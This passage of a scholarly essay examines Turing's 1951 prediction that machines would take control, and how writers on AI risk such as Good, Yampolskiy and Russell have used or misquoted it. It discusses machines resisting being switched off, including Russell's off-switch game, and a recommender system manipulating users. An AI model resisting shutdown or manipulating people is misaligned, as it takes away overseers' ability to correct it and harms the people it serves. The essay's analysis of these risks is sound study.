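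Gonçalves sees in these phrases an early picture of Turing as an irresponsible scientist. That reads too much into the word "Frankenstein". Mays used it for the concept of a machine-mind, because he thought our ideas of minds and of machines do not fit together. Mays's main complaint was that thinking involves private feelings, which machines lack. Even if he was right, a machine without feelings could still outwit people, so his paper has little bearing on the prediction.

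Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges wrote in 1983 that there was a Shelley in Turing but also a Frankenstein, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". The comparison to Shelley, the poet, was originally Jefferson's. Gonçalves replies that Frankenstein abandoned his creature without any upbringing, whereas Turing planned a long education for his. He adds that Turing had no wish to build artificial people. In the BBC talk, Turing hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. But the machines that Turing expected to take control would have been educated, so his plan to educate them doesn't clear him of irresponsibility. Hodges was also describing Turing's temperament rather than his beliefs. On those, Hodges writes on his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that Turing considered machine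 intelligence an important conjecture to guide research, not a dogma.

Jack Copeland was more dismissive. In 2004 he called Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves understands him to mean that Turing's remarks were childish comedy, but Copeland seems to mean only that the idea has become a cliché. It was already fairly worn by 1951, after two decades of magazine stories about machines replacing people. Still, a person can sincerely believe a cliché, and Copeland was judging the idea more than Turing's intentions.

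Proudfoot makes the best-known case for reading the passages as humour. She calls Turing's response to fears about AI "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and thinks he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. Her main evidence is the line about pigs and rats, which by itself sounds like laughing off the danger. But Turing used the animals to explain why people feel safe, then immediately told his listeners that this feeling did not apply to machines, where the danger was much closer.

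The Oxford University Press article goes further and says that Turing signalled his irony by citing Butler's satire, *Erewhon*. It attaches the citation to the remark about pigs and rats in the BBC talk, but Turing did not mention the book there. It is also unclear what citing Butler would signal. Proudfoot thinks Butler was ridiculing the opponents of machines, while Gonçalves thinks he was satirising Darwin's theory of evolution. Taylor and Dorin find that Butler kept changing his mind, and that by 1872 he feared machines might harm humanity. Because people read the book in such different ways, a reference to it cannot settle what Turing meant.

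Gonçalves himself thinks Turing was writing satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who guard their power. He has good evidence that they were the target. In 1947 Turing said the "masters" of the computer might refuse to let it take their jobs, and would surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He teased intellectuals again in 1948 and 1950, and in the "Heretical Theory" he described them as worried about their jobs. Gonçalves also believes Turing sincerely thought such machines were possible.

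He is less convincing when he adds that Turing hoped the machines would spread power more evenly. He infers this partly from a remark that proud owners would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said, which suggests that individuals would own and teach them. Turing did not say that this would make society more equal, and it is hard to see how power would be spread more evenly if the machines had taken control. Turing was also not targeting only intellectuals, since he said that we should feel humbled "as a species" and called our powers feeble.

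Turing's replies to people who found the idea too dreadful are better evidence of what he believed. In 1948 he wrote that everyone who admitted the possibility of machine rivals agreed that it would be "very disagreeable", and he did not contradict them. In 1950 he described the "heads in the sand" objection, which held that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He did not think this needed refuting. He wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate" and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

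Here Turing jokes at the expense of frightened people, but he does not deny that they have something to fear. His point was that an outcome can be dreadful and still happen. He took the same position in the BBC talk, where he granted that the danger could cause anxiety and refused to offer comfort. If he had thought the fear was silly, the easiest reply would have been that thinking machines would do no harm, but he did not say that in any of these texts.

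People who knew Turing thought he could be humorous and serious at the same time. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, but still thought he was trying to persuade. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". According to IEEE Spectrum, the BBC producer Archibald Clow found him "excessively cautious" in 1950, and suspected that this was because the *Mind* paper had been badly received. If Clow was right, Turing is unlikely to have put the passage about being superseded into his talk carelessly.

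Turing's irony shows whom he was teasing and how much he enjoyed it, but nothing he wrote suggests that he meant the opposite of what he said and expected people to stay in charge of machines that had surpassed them. It is much less clear how likely he thought it was that machines would take control. He stated that conclusion in one sentence and based it on an assumption made for the sake of argument. The only precaution he mentioned was turning off the power, and he continued to recommend the research.

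## How writers on AI risk have used Turing

Turing did not explain what would make machines far more intelligent than humans, or why greater intelligence would put them in control. Writers on AI risk now usually explain the first by machines improving themselves and the second by machines pursuing the wrong objectives. They often present these ideas alongside a quotation from Turing, so readers can easily credit him with more than he wrote.

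### From the child machine to self-improving AI

I. J. Good was chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team, and from 1941 the two men talked about chess-playing machines and how to mechanise thought. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), quotes the 1965 passage in which Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, traces the idea to a text Good wrote in 1959.

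Turing had part of this idea. He wrote in his 1950 paper that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", and he expected this in the near future. His child machine also changes as it learns, though a person revises its basic design. Good added that a machine which had improved itself would be better at making the next improvement. Turing had not said this, and until then the idea had appeared mostly in science fiction.

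Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, blurs the difference between Turing's child machine and machines that improve themselves. He opens his survey with the child machine and writes that Good, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann "echoed" Turing's approach. In the passages he quotes, Minsky predicts a rapid evolutionary process once programs can really improve themselves, and von Neumann describes a threshold of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves. None of the three mentions a child or an education. Turing's passage discusses bringing a machine up to the level of an adult, but not beyond it.

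Yampolskiy distinguishes ordinary self-improving software, which gets better at a task, usually with diminishing returns, from recursively self-improving software, which also "gets better at getting better". His example of the ordinary kind is a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone applies it to itself, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second and soon nothing, so it improves itself without an intelligence explosion. A child machine that gets better at chess also belongs with the ordinary kind.

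Yampolskiy also cites the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if every AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will produce a superintelligence. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Turing did not address that assumption.

Yampolskiy knew of no recursively self-improving software in 2015, but he described an indirect version, in which human scientists use improving software to build better AI. By late 2026 that was a fair description of the leading AI companies, where models wrote most of the code and did a growing share of the research.

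According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Bostrom's book connects this idea with Turing. *Field Research Paper*, a student's literature review, notes that Bostrom quotes Turing's plan to develop a child machine by a faster version of evolution. Bostrom's seed AI, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises it, starts out modest and becomes impressive by improving "its own architecture". Both proposals begin with a modest machine. In Turing's, an experimenter judges each child machine and decides what to change, but the later stages of a seed AI remove that role and the human check it provided.

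### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers doubted that a machine could improve itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy", because every learning program so far had stopped improving at some disappointing level. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the objection, starting from Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years. That comes to 3,000 person-years, while raising a child machine would take part of one adult's time for about twenty years, which is less than 1 per cent as much. Hall agreed that it made sense to program the ability to learn first, but admitted that nobody had managed it in half a century. The best-known attempts, Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, worked well for a while and then stopped making progress.

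The critics could also point out that chimpanzees learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. A program that learns quickly does so because it is biased towards certain kinds of answer, which makes it worse at finding others.

Hall replied that the same difficulty should have stalled evolution at single-celled life, but did not. The example of science persuaded him most. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in his ways and dies. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall could see no upper bound on what it might learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so he concluded that open-ended improvement is possible.

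Science is good evidence that learning can continue for a very long time. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because scientists have accumulated knowledge and instruments without redesigning their own brains. Hall's community is closer to Turing's 1951 lecture, in which he said machines would sharpen their wits by talking to one another, than to anything in Good. Hall does not mention the lecture and cites only Turing's 1950 paper.

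Hall was not alarmed by his conclusion. He thought a takeoff would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists and would therefore be slow. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well. That removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, though it does not show that each improvement will make the next one easier.

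### Stuart Russell and the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has done the most to make Turing's 1951 remarks part of the public argument about AI. He has also used one of them in technical work. He and his colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, open *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) with Turing's BBC talk and ask how hard it would be to carry out "Turing's idea" of turning off the power at strategic moments.

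Turing mentioned the power switch only in passing, as something people might manage to use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether the machine would let people switch it off. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

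In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it estimates that the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average, and the robot does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

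The result depends on the robot's doubt about whether its plan is good. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it would lose something if the human sometimes made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to wait, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also assume that the robot's goal is to serve the human, so the theorem shows how a robot with that goal would behave, but not how to give it that goal.

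Russell quotes Turing's sentence about machines taking control in his public talks. He showed it near the start of his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, and then explained how people could lose control. Engineers build machines to pursue an objective that people specify, but people cannot completely specify what they want. A social media system told to maximise clicks can learn what people like, or it can change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. A wrong objective does more damage when the machine is more capable. Russell's remedy, as in the off-switch game, is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences while treating them as uncertain.

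This argument supplies the step from intelligence to control that Turing left out, and people can dispute it without disputing Turing. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a response to Russell's BBC Reith Lectures that year, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet "imbecilic" enough to misunderstand its instructions. But Russell's machine could understand that people disliked what it was doing and continue anyway, if pleasing them was not its objective. Pinker also objects that people clever enough to build such a machine would surely test it before handing over control. This objection is harder to dismiss. Its strength depends on whether tests can reveal what objective a machine has learned, and on whether people would wait for the results.

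Russell sometimes presents his own ideas as Turing's. On a 2020 slide, he labelled as "Turing's point" the question of how people can keep power for ever over entities more powerful than themselves. Turing did not ask that in 1951; he only said what to expect. In a 2024 speech for the Kavli Prizes, published as *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, Russell quoted Turing's words about control accurately and added, "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it." Turing never said that the machines would hurt anyone, and in Butler's milder version they look after people.

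### What happens to the quotation

Russell's slide has an ellipsis in place of Turing's remark that machines would not die and could learn from one another, which was his reason for expecting them to pull ahead. The slide also ends the quotation at "take control", without indicating that Turing went on to say "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Muehlhauser cuts the same words but marks the omission. Leaving them out changes the meaning, because the reference to Butler was Turing's only hint about how machines would take control. It most likely meant that people would gradually come to depend on machines, but without it an audience can just as easily imagine a revolt.

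Writers on AI risk have cut more from Turing's BBC talk. Turing put an "if" and his figure of a thousand years between "this new danger" and the anxiety it can give us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out both without marking the omission. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, prints the same shortened sentence straight after the one about feeling humbled. Turing did say that we can feel anxiety about this, but the omission makes the danger sound closer and more certain. In Wilks's version the danger also seems to be humiliation, whereas Turing meant that machines might supersede us.

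Prospect gets the source of Turing's words wrong. It describes the 1950 paper and then combines sentences from the lecture and the BBC talk as things Turing said "at the time". Each sentence is close to what he wrote, but a reader would conclude that he published the prediction in his most famous paper, when he made it in a lecture that was not printed until after his death.

Russell was probably not the source of the error, although Prospect's writer had attended his first Reith Lecture. Russell gave the correct year in his Kavli speech, and so did APC, a network of internet campaigners, in its article about the Reith Lectures.

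APC instead slightly misquotes Turing, as "we should expect the machines to take control". ScienceNorway's introduction to Russell's Kavli speech also misquotes him, as "We should expect that machines will take control". Turing wrote "we should have to expect", which in the English of his day meant "we would have to expect". He was drawing a consequence from an assumption he had made for the sake of argument. The newer versions make it sound like a forecast, or even advice. The change is small, and much less serious than leaving out Butler or the thousand years.

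Writers on AI risk have also quoted Good incompletely. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yampolskiy and Prospect both leave out the proviso, the part that matters most to anyone worried about losing control, so Good sounds more confident than he was.

### Are these founding texts?

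Turing has a good claim to being the first computer scientist to warn about AI, and no one who has done so since has had more standing in the field. He said in 1951 that machines would overtake people and take control, eight years before the first text by Good in Muehlhauser's timeline. He also saw that people would think of the off switch, and that having one would not settle the matter.

But Butler was much earlier, publishing "Darwin among the Machines" under the name Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves speak of more than 150 years of debate, which goes back to about that time. In January 2025 Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reported that Butler's letter was circulating again after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew attention to it. Writers can evidently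 use the letter for the same purpose as Turing's lecture, though it lacks a scientist's authority.

A founding text should also have influenced later work, and there is little sign that the control passage did. The lecture probably had few readers for decades. Bostrom writes that the pioneers of AI mostly gave no thought to risk, which would be strange if one of their founding documents had warned them of it. In the lecture, Turing proposed no safeguards and no research into the problem, so he left no programme for others to take up.

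The child machine has had more influence than the prediction. Hall starts from Turing's argument for teaching a machine and tests whether such a machine could keep learning. Good was probably influenced by Turing too, since the two talked during the war, but Good's central idea was his own. Yampolskiy uses the child machine as little more than an opening quotation in his survey, since his definitions don't depend on it.

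Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a question from Turing's remark about the power switch, but they built their model on recent work about machines that resist shutdown. Muehlhauser was looking for earlier examples of a concern that people already had. Russell's argument about objectives does not depend on the Turing quotation, and some accounts of Russell's work omit it. An August 2026 article about him in Air Mail mentions Turing only for his test.

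Writers on risk can reply that they quote Turing to show that the worry is old and came from inside the field. This is a fair answer to some critics. Wilks traces the idea back to Turing and Good but argues that science fiction helped to revive it in Bostrom's book. Prospect sees no particular reason to trust Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk on the subject, since neither is an expert in AI. Turing was an expert, but that does not make his prediction true, and he gave only a few sentences of argument for it.

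In the abstract of a later talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell writes that Turing was right to be concerned but "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". This overstates Turing's view in the lecture, where he predicted a loss of control but did not call it doom.
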